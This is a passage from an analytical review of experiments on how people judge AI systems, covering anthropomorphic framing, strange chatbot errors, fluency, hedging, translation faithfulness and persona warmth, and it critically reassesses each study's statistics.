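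The researchers introduced the AI to half the participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and instructions that described what Morgan does in the active voice. For the other half, they called it a "black box" and removed every human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group (*p* = 0.016). The black box group also chose the best policy more often (73% compared with 55%, *p* = 0.046). The AI had the same success rates in both groups, so its presentation changed only the participants' judgement.

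The percentages come from groups of 59 and 58 people, so about 20 people chose full adoption in one group and 9 in the black box group. In an earlier sample of about 300, the black box group also chose full adoption less often, but it didn't choose the best policy more often. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time.

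The black box description also lowered people's initial estimates of the AI. After adjusting for this, the difference in full adoption was still about 20 percentage points. By the end, the black box group's beliefs about the AI's performance on easy problems no longer predicted their beliefs about its performance on hard ones, which suggests weaker projection. But the two descriptions differed in name, picture, animation and grammar all at once. Calling something a black box may also warn people to expect surprises, and that warning could have affected the results more than the missing human features did.

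### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

The remaining experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux concerned Dewey, a real chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock question with an answer that the site's staff have checked, so its mistakes are usually good answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain whether a car seat belongs in the front or the back, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to the parent, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

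The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and parents rated both replies equally unhelpful. Other parents estimated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way, and they rated one misunderstanding in each pair as much more likely than the other. In the summer of 2024, 905 parents and expectant parents read three helpful conversations followed by two failures. Of these, 451 people saw the more reasonable failures and 454 saw the stranger ones.

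Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further after the strange errors than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who saw strange errors and 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, but those are only about 6 and 15 people.

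A human adviser who answers a question about car seats with advice about baby food has probably not been listening. Dewey can make the same mistake because it chooses its reply with a similarity score that only partly matches human ideas of similarity, yet users rate most of its answers as very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux infer that people read too much into the strange errors. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether chatbots that make stranger errors are also less accurate overall, which is what users would need to know. The researchers do not call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI would take longer to learn what it can do by going task by task, with no assumptions about what is difficult.

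### Generalizing from one answer to another

Vafa and colleagues looked beyond school mathematics and parenting, collecting 18,972 examples of people generalizing across 79 kinds of task, from law and literature to logic puzzles. In each example, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that connects the answer people have seen to their new estimate.

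For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They learn nothing about an AI's arithmetic, for instance, from its right answer about a television sitcom. The researchers used the language model BERT to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They also used BERT to model human beliefs. Given one pair where people's estimates changed and one where they did not, it ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right.

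BERT's predictions partly fit the ability model. It predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. The lack of generalization between distant subjects suggests that people think in terms of several abilities, perhaps one for mathematics and physics and another for literature.

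Some generalizations were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions the players in a soccer puzzle had swapped, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second puzzle right.

The calculus example described earlier, where a better model does worse because users trust it with the wrong subject, is one case of a general result. The result covers any two models that each get some questions right and some wrong, where the better one can answer everything the weaker one can. Vafa and colleagues prove that there is always some way of choosing questions for each model that makes the weaker one perform better. This happens when users give the weaker model mostly questions it can answer and the stronger model mostly questions it can't. The proof doesn't show that this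 happens often.

The researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models from the 2023 generation, ranging from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. For a user who hands over a question whenever success seems more likely than not, right and wrong answers count equally. Under this weighting, GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best (0.569, against 0.466 for Alpaca). For a cautious user who requires 99% confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 came last (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca).

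Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly. The reversal is weaker evidence for this than it may appear. The gap is small, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions, so nobody handed work to these models. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost exactly one minus the average confidence people place in wrong answers. That confidence is about 61% for Alpaca and 62% for GPT-4. The score doesn't account for how many answers are wrong. At these confidence levels, a model that got 40 of 100 questions wrong would produce about 24 misplaced expectations, and one that got 10 wrong would produce about 6. A better reading of the result is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, though GPT-4 made fewer of them.

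### Conflicting evidence on easy errors

Long before chatbots, people judged automated aids more harshly for failing easy tasks. In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, people searched for targets using either an aid that missed easy targets or one that missed only difficult ones. People whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they needed it most, and their own performance suffered. An overseer does the same when they reject an AI's good advice because of an unrelated silly error.

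Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, found a penalty too, although it was smaller than the penalty for making any mistake at all. In the main comparison, 33 people watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone that an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100:

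- 95.0 when it found everyone
- 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see
- 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight

Missing someone who was barely visible lowered ratings by almost 29 points, to about 70, and missing someone obvious lowered them by about another 12 points.

Some of the extra 12 points may not be due to how easy the task was. People who are hard to see are often far away, so the train has more time to brake. Obvious misses also tended to involve the AI losing someone it had already detected, which looks strange in its own right. Danger had the largest effect. Ratings averaged 36.3 when a hard-to-see person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 when one was far away and off the tracks. Participants judged the AI partly on how dangerous the situation was, even though the instructions said that it could only detect people and could not assess danger.

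*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Those who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is the expected value of the reward, so someone who is 60% sure of success should bid $0.30.

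More errors lowered the mean bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.161) and was smaller than the researchers had predicted. Participants also completed a questionnaire about AI's usefulness before and after, and their expectations fell more after errors on easy diagrams (*p* = 0.036). That test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.07, so this evidence is tentative too.

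### Why the results might differ

Chance is one possible explanation. The estimated effect of easy errors on bids was about $0.01, with a standard error of the same size, so a rough 95% interval runs from −$0.01 to $0.03. Two additional errors lowered bids by $0.02 or $0.03. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that failing on easy diagrams lowers bids as much as making two more errors does.

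The bids were also an insensitive measure. Here, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.20 more per attempt than one that succeeds half the time ($0.45 versus $0.25), yet the average bid changed by only $0.06. Participants wrote their own prompts, so their bids may have partly reflected their confidence in their own prompting. If a large change in the error rate had so little effect, a subtler change in the kind of error would be hard to detect.

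Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange mistake might lower people's beliefs about a tool without changing what they will pay for it. Their questionnaire result fits this, but its items were about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", rather than the diagram tool. Other experiments did find effects on behaviour, so the difference between belief and behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. Parents were less likely to choose the chatbot after strange errors, and people in the 2006 study overruled their aid more often.

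They also suggest that people can tolerate an uneven tool if they can see where it fails. People accept, for example, that a calculator can do arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, the failures were all at one end of the range of complexity, and participants saw the diagrams in roughly ascending or descending order, so the pattern was easy to learn. The parenting chatbot's errors had no visible pattern. In the Morgan experiment, however, a third of the Morgan group still gave the AI every problem, even though the problems were colour-coded and people saw 60 results. A learnable pattern may help only when people don't already think of the system as a kind of person.

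The ability model offers a simpler explanation, because everyone in the diagram experiment saw successes as well as failures. Those who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, which should have raised their estimate of its ability. In the worked example, the chance that the agent is strong is 33% after an easy failure and a hard success, and 40% after a hard failure and an easy success. That gap is 7 points, compared with 19 when the observer sees only the failure. In the Rasch model, the simplest logistic model used to score tests, the gap disappears because the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. People could therefore reason exactly as Dreyfuss and Raux describe and still bid almost the same after easy and hard errors.

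This explanation fits most of the other results. In the school mathematics experiment, people saw a single result before revising their estimate. In the parenting experiment, both groups saw the same three successes, so there were no extra successes to offset the strange errors. Müller asked people to rate each image sequence separately. The 2006 study fits less clearly, because its aid found difficult targets while missing easy ones. But its users may not have been able to tell when the aid was right about a target they could hardly see themselves. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the diagram experiment, showing everyone the same successes and varying only the failures.

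It is therefore important for an overseer to know which of a system's results people have seen. Someone who has seen the whole record may weigh a silly mistake sensibly, but a colleague who has heard only about the mistake has no other results to compare it with.

People may also have become used to AI's unevenness. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. The analysis was exploratory, but the difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Familiarity with AI would also help explain why a 2026 study found less of an effect than one that recruited people in 2023.

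He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found contrary evidence on a related kind of projection. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, they asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much to share, and then to predict what GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also expected the model to share their own tastes, about as strongly as they expected other people to. Cautious people, for example, predicted cautious choices. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate, and their own preferences influenced their predictions about as much.

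People may find it easier to learn that an AI can be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another than to learn that it would choose differently from them. Widely shared blunders reveal its uneven abilities, but nothing similar reveals a difference in preferences. In a theoretical model, He and colleagues show that misjudging an agent's preferences can lead people to delegate too much. An overseer might leave a decision entirely to an agent, assuming it would make the same choice the overseer would.

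### Trust that rises despite a mistake

In most of these experiments the researchers chose which mistakes people saw, but in a study described in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, users asked their own questions. The 254 participants had 551 open-ended conversations with chatbots, and many asked trick questions to see whether the system would make a mistake. Participants' ratings of the system's trustworthiness rose over the conversation whether or not they had noticed a problem. Many who saw a mistake still trusted the system more afterwards than before.

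This can be consistent with the train and diagram experiments, where mistakes clearly counted against the AI, because a mistake can lower trust by itself while the conversation as a whole raises it. For example, the agent described earlier, whose success does not depend on difficulty, has a 90% success rate if it is strong and 50% if it is weak. After four good answers and one bad one, the chance that it is strong has risen from 50% to about 68%. Trust can therefore reasonably rise after a mostly successful conversation, and the Maryland result does not show that people ignored the mistakes.

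The problem lies more in the questions people ask. Participants tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal. Suppose a well-made chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb 99% of the time, and a badly made one refuses 97% of the time. If a user initially thinks the two are equally likely, a refusal raises the chance that the chatbot is well made from 50% to only 50.5%. Users who treat the refusal as a test of the chatbot's overall quality will gain far more confidence than that. Jan Tolsdorf, who led the first phase of the study, said that lay users seem to lack effective ways to probe a model's limits, particularly for subtle harms such as implicit bias or social manipulation.

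The University of Maryland researchers also think that a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations encouraged trust. If so, presentation caused part of the rise, but the conversations differed in both content and presentation, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

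## Experiments on fluency, length and expressed confidence

A student who does not understand momentum will usually struggle to write a clear, detailed paragraph about it, so such a paragraph is evidence that its writer understands the subject. Suppose 80% of students who understand momentum write well about it, compared with 20% of those who don't. A reader who starts at even odds and then reads a good paragraph should be 80% sure that its writer understands momentum (0.80/(0.80 + 0.20)).

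A language model writes well even about things it gets wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that a model generates text by predicting the next most likely word from patterns in its training data, and likely words can add up to a false statement. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, UC Berkeley professor Dan Klein calls such systems "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines". If 98% of a model's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones read well, a reader who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 51% on seeing that it is well written.

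Readers may still be right to believe a fluent answer. If a model gets 95% of questions of some kind right, it is reasonable to be about 95% confident in its answers to them. The model's record justifies that confidence, and the prose adds almost no further evidence, but most readers don't know the record. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

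Readers who place unjustified confidence in a fluent answer lack vigilance only if they had some way to find the error. In several of the main experiments, they had almost no way to do so.

### Explanations of answers that readers could not check

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well people and language models can tell whether a model's answer is right. They tested three older models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) on 350 multiple-choice exam questions each, and GPT-4o mini (2024) on 336 trivia questions.

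For the exam questions, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D and rescaled the four numbers to add up to one. For example, if the letters had probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's confidence in A would be 0.45/0.75, or 60%. For the trivia questions, GPT-4o mini first gave an answer. They then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to "true" relative to "false".

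In an experiment measuring human confidence, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the exam questions, GPT-3.5's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75, while readers' estimates reached 0.59, not far above the chance level of 0.5. The results for the other two models were similar. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

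People were also too confident in the answers to the exam questions, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set of exam questions right but 55% of the chosen ones, and GPT-4o mini's score on the trivia questions fell from 85% to 63%. Someone who correctly expected GPT-4o mini to do well on ordinary trivia would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions cannot explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM 2's scores were almost the same on both sets (51% and 50%) and its readers had the largest calibration error of all.

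The participants had little chance of catching the errors. On a typical exam topic, they expected to answer between 30% and 45% of the questions correctly themselves, and the researchers asked the people judging trivia not to look anything up. With GPT-3.5, even participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at judging its answers. The experiment therefore shows that people form mistaken beliefs from explanations, but not that they neglected to check them.

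### The effect of length

Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third kind, about 9 words long, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were most confident in the answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in the bare statements. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

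Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. The comparison between long and short explanations supports this best, because readers might trust a bare statement less for lacking reasons, whatever its length. In human writing, length, like good prose, is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to write 115 sensible words about a subject one does not know. But a single line in the prompt can make a language model write 115 words instead of 34.

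### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Expressed confidence had a strong effect too. Readers' estimates were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure".

Some of that effect may have come from the content, because asking a model to sound unsure could spoil its reasoning. For the question about the colliding carts, GPT-3.5's short, hesitant explanation started with the correct answer, velocity, but ended by giving D, linear momentum, as correct. A reader who lost confidence after that was reacting to more than the tone. In a follow-up with 81 people, the researchers asked the models to rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone. This kept more of the original reasoning, and the results were similar.

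In the simulation described earlier, the researchers kept only the ratings where a model's wording matched its confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE): model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
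| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (AUC): model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

When the wording of answers matched the model's confidence, the calibration gap between the model and its readers shrank by about 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. Readers of GPT-4o mini ended up better calibrated than the model. The gap in discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, narrowed by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini.

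These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, which is about half the improvement over ordinary explanations that the table shows.

Wording that matches the model's confidence also gives readers no more information than that confidence does. The confidence has an AUC of about 0.75, so when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence roughly a quarter of the time.

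Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's ordinary explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. First, training may reward answers that people find convincing. Second, the model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so the most likely next words may be those that support the choice.

### What a hedge means to its reader

Matching words to confidence only works if readers understand the words as intended. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases:

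- 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's"
- 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's"
- 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's"
- 96% for "I am certain it's"

The percentages for all the phrases are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the difference between doubt and certainty could not. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this was a simulated trivia task without real model outputs.

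People also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying confidence in seven languages. They asked up to ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each answer. English speakers' ranges ran from 39% to 61% on average, so even a single reader typically took a hedge to cover more than 20 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than others to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the most certain ones.

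The model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the differences may come partly from the phrases rather than the readers. Readers may also disagree more than the data show. The researchers excluded six people as inattentive for giving low figures to confident phrases or high figures to doubtful ones, but some of them may simply have read the phrases differently.

Percentages would avoid this ambiguity, but the ones a model states can be less well calibrated than its hedges. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how consistently it gave the same answer over repeated attempts, its hedging phrases, and finally the percentages it stated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.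 It also cites 2025 research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which may be when users most need to know how sure the model is.

### Hedging when readers can look things up

A hedge may be more useful to someone who can check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine with links to sources, and everyone could use any other resource. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, it expressed doubt on half the questions, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

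When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. This does not establish that first-person doubt works better, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

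The hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers, so they gave no clue about which answers to reject. The gain in accuracy must have come from somewhere else. A participant's expected accuracy is

$$A = r\,a_R + (1-r)(1-a_W)$$

where *r* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a*_R is the share of its right answers that the participant accepts, and *a*_W is the share of its wrong answers that the participant accepts. With *r* at 0.5, accuracy rises only if the hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than they reduce acceptance of right ones. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that people did rely less on the wrong answers, though they still relied on them too much. The likeliest explanation is that doubt prompted some people to think harder or use other sources. If so, the people who saw no hedges had been less vigilant than they could have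 been.

Hedging at random can help users when an AI is often wrong but harm them when it is usually right. Suppose that hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 65% and of right answers from 85% to 80%. If the AI is right half the time, users' accuracy in accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones rises from 52.5% to 57.5%. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 78.5% to 75.5%, because the hedges lead them to reject more additional right answers than wrong ones. In that second case, hedging only the wrong answers would raise accuracy to 80%.

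Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with 192 people, using uncertainty scores from a real model in place of invented hedges. Participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again right on half of them, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw the same answers with one of three displays:

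- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram showing the uncertainty of each step in the argument
- shading on each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. The shaded words made people agree with it more. The shading showed how predictable each word was, which is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. A false statement made of predictable words would have had little shading, and readers may have taken that as a sign that it was true, although the experiment did not test this.

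People who saw the diagram searched the web and followed links less often, although they were free to do both. Villavicencio and colleagues think they relied on the uncertainty scores instead of checking facts independently. It is unclear whether this was a mistake. The questions were difficult, and if searching rarely settled them, people lost little by skipping it. The diagram differed from the bar and the shading in both design and level of detail, so a different diagram might not have the same effect.

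Showing people sources may work better than showing them scores. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers. They also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot such contradictions without knowing the subject.

Many people do not check a chatbot's claims even when checking is easy. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers found that a verification tool can make users more sceptical. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report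 that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 477 participants. It adds that checking the facts protected people from the false health advice, but only about half of them checked. If the errors were as glaring as the researchers suggest, those who accepted them without using the tool were not vigilant enough.

### Readable translations that lose content

In the medical experiments, people had to consult another source to check an answer. Readers who have a source text beside its translation can compare the two directly. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readers notice when an AI translation reads well but leaves things out.

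Researchers told 306 English speakers that a system called TransLingo would translate a text into Chinese and back into English, but they had prepared all the outputs in advance. One version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase designed to be easy to read. For the other, a researcher revised the paraphrase to restore content that it had simplified or dropped. Participants read either two simple stories, with sentences averaging 15 words, or two passages from a translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. They saw the original and final English texts together and rated the translation's quality against the original from 1 to 7.

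People preferred the more faithful version of the simple stories, rating it 5.85 against 5.27. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost the same (5.23 and 5.21), even though automatic comparisons with the originals favoured the faithful version there too. On COMET, an automatic score for translation quality, the faithful version led by more for the *Meditations* (0.753 against 0.670) than for the stories (0.914 against 0.869).

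Opinions of the system followed the same pattern. With the simple stories, people who saw the faithful version rated TransLingo as more intelligent and trusted it more (7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.7). With the *Meditations*, neither rating differed reliably between the versions. The ratings therefore reflected faithfulness only when the source was easy to follow. Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", meaning that people can see the evidence but don't reflect it in their overall judgement.

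The study is weaker evidence of a lapse of vigilance than it first appears, since readers could have noticed the missing content and still liked the easier version. A single rating of overall quality cannot separate readability from faithfulness. Asking participants to list what the translation had left out would have tested their vigilance more directly. The 95% interval for the difference on the *Meditations* also runs from 0.38 points in favour of the readable version to 0.41 in favour of the faithful one, so the study could have missed a modest preference either way.

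The comparison between the readable and faithful versions was not randomised. The researchers collected ratings of the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, while the public was becoming more familiar with AI. A general change in attitudes would not easily explain why the versions differed for the stories but not for the *Meditations*. However, the two kinds of text also differed in genre, age and length, and there were only two of each, so sentence difficulty may not explain the pattern.

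If difficulty is the reason, participants may have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, as in the flight simulator discussion. Comparing two 15-word sentences takes a few seconds, but comparing a 72-word sentence with its paraphrase takes much more effort, and participants lost nothing by missing an omission. Someone translating a contract or a medical letter would have more reason to make that effort. But people who need a translation usually can't read one of the two languages, so they couldn't make the comparison.

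## Experiments on persona, warmth and humour

A reader who cannot check a translation can still form an impression of the translator. Psychologists describe such impressions along two main dimensions, warmth (how friendly, good-natured and sincere someone seems) and competence (how intelligent, skilled and responsible they seem). Most people would rate a toddler high on warmth and low on competence, and a shrewd executive the other way round.

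Perceived competence is a rough measure of how capable an AI seems. An AI's warmth isn't necessarily related to how often it is right. If a warm manner changes people's estimates of the AI's ability but not the quality of its answers, presentation has distorted those estimates.

A persona or label also creates expectations, which can affect later judgements in two opposite ways. In assimilation, people's impression moves towards what they expected. In contrast, people react to the gap between expectation and experience, so modest expectations lead to pleasant surprise and high ones to disappointment. One formula covers both:

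$$\text{rating} = q + k\,(e - q)$$

Here *q* is the quality of the work, *e* is the quality the person expected, and *k* is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Suppose an assistant's work deserves 3 out of 5, and introducing it as an expert raises expectations to 4. If *k* is 0.5, people rate the work 3.5. If *k* is −0.5, they rate it 2.5.

### A travel agent introduced as a toddler

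Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two predictions in two experiments with 260 people in total. In the first, 140 people planned a trip from Montreal by text chat with what they thought was an AI, but five trained customer-support workers wrote the replies. The workers kept a neutral tone and used a fixed database of flights and hotels. Before the chat, four groups of participants read that the bot was modelled on either a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, with a different description for each group. A fifth group read no description. The workers did not know which description each participant had seen.

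| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to help and cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The low-competence labels reduced expected usability by 0.69 points and raised the later rating by 0.44, so *k* was about −0.6. The second experiment used a wider range of labels with 120 people. Willingness to keep using the agent was 4.42 when it was labelled a toddler, 3.55 when it was labelled a "young student" and 3.35 when it was labelled a trained professional. Most of the benefit came from the toddler label, and the differences among the more competent labels were not significant.

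Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of a system they expect to be competent. The usability ratings only partly support this, because they rose during the chat under the high-competence labels too, from 3.10 to 3.58. On average, the agent did better than people expected under both kinds of label, but people expected less of it when it was labelled a toddler or teenager.

The experiment is limited evidence about how people estimate ability, because its usability questions asked whether the agent was frustrating, easy to use, in need of correction and able to meet the person's requirements. Someone could give the "toddler" the highest ratings for booking a hotel and still think it less capable than the "executive" at harder tasks. In the second experiment, a group that saw no label used the agent and then chose the description that best fitted it. On average, they rated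 it about as competent as a recent graduate. Asking the labelled groups the same question would have shown whether the "toddler" label still lowered their estimate of the agent after they had seen its work.

The agent was also as good as a person at its task. People might react differently to a bad agent. If it were labelled a toddler, they might excuse its failures or take them as proof that the label was accurate.

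Before people use a system, the low-competence label lowers their expectations, so an overseer setting its permissions in advance might underestimate what it can do. In a third experiment, 80 people who only read a description were much less interested in trying the systems labelled low-competence (1.50 out of 5, compared with 2.95). After a successful session, the same label makes people more eager to keep using the system, so they may rely on it too much.

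### Whether warmth makes an AI seem more able

Unlike a label, which changes what people expect, a persona prompt changes how the AI behaves throughout the conversation. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Each of 58 people tried all nine combinations while discussing biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

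Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale and perceived usefulness by 0.53. The same change in prompted competence raised trust by 2.31 points and perceived usefulness by 3.02. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.31 points, while competence had no significant effect on those ratings.

A model told to show minimal competence may give worse answers as well as sound less capable, in which case people were right to trust it less. The effect of warmth is better evidence about presentation, although a very cold prompt could also make replies less helpful. Everyone saw every combination, so the differences may have been more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses one assistant.

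Experiments that measured perceived competence directly have mostly found that a warmer manner has little effect on it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with GPT-5, which was instructed to act either extroverted or introverted. They rated the extroverted version as warmer (3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.03) but not significantly more competent (3.90, compared with 3.82). Trust in the two versions was almost the same. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so a large average effect on perceived competence is unlikely in conversations of this kind.

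Introverted participants rated the introverted model as less competent than extroverted participants did. Eder and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have been hard to keep going when both sides were reserved.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) reports a similar split between ratings of warmth and competence. Participants who saw a chatbot's "thinking" written in an emotionally supportive style rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71, compared with 4.01 among those who saw no thinking. The type of thinking had no significant effect on perceived competence.

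In *CompanionSim* (2026), a chatbot's claims to have a relationship with the user made it seem less likeable and lowered cognitive trust, which is based on judgements of competence and reliability. This kind of warmth could therefore make an assistant seem less able than it is.

*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) found the opposite in IT support, where users saw an emotion-sensitive chatbot as more competent and trustworthy than an insensitive one. Noticing frustration is part of a help desk's job, so users may reasonably have counted it as a skill. This skill would be less relevant to how well an assistant writes code.

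### A rational style and invented statistics

The style of an argument affected perceived competence more clearly than extroversion did. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was collecting donations for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each prompted to be optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional.

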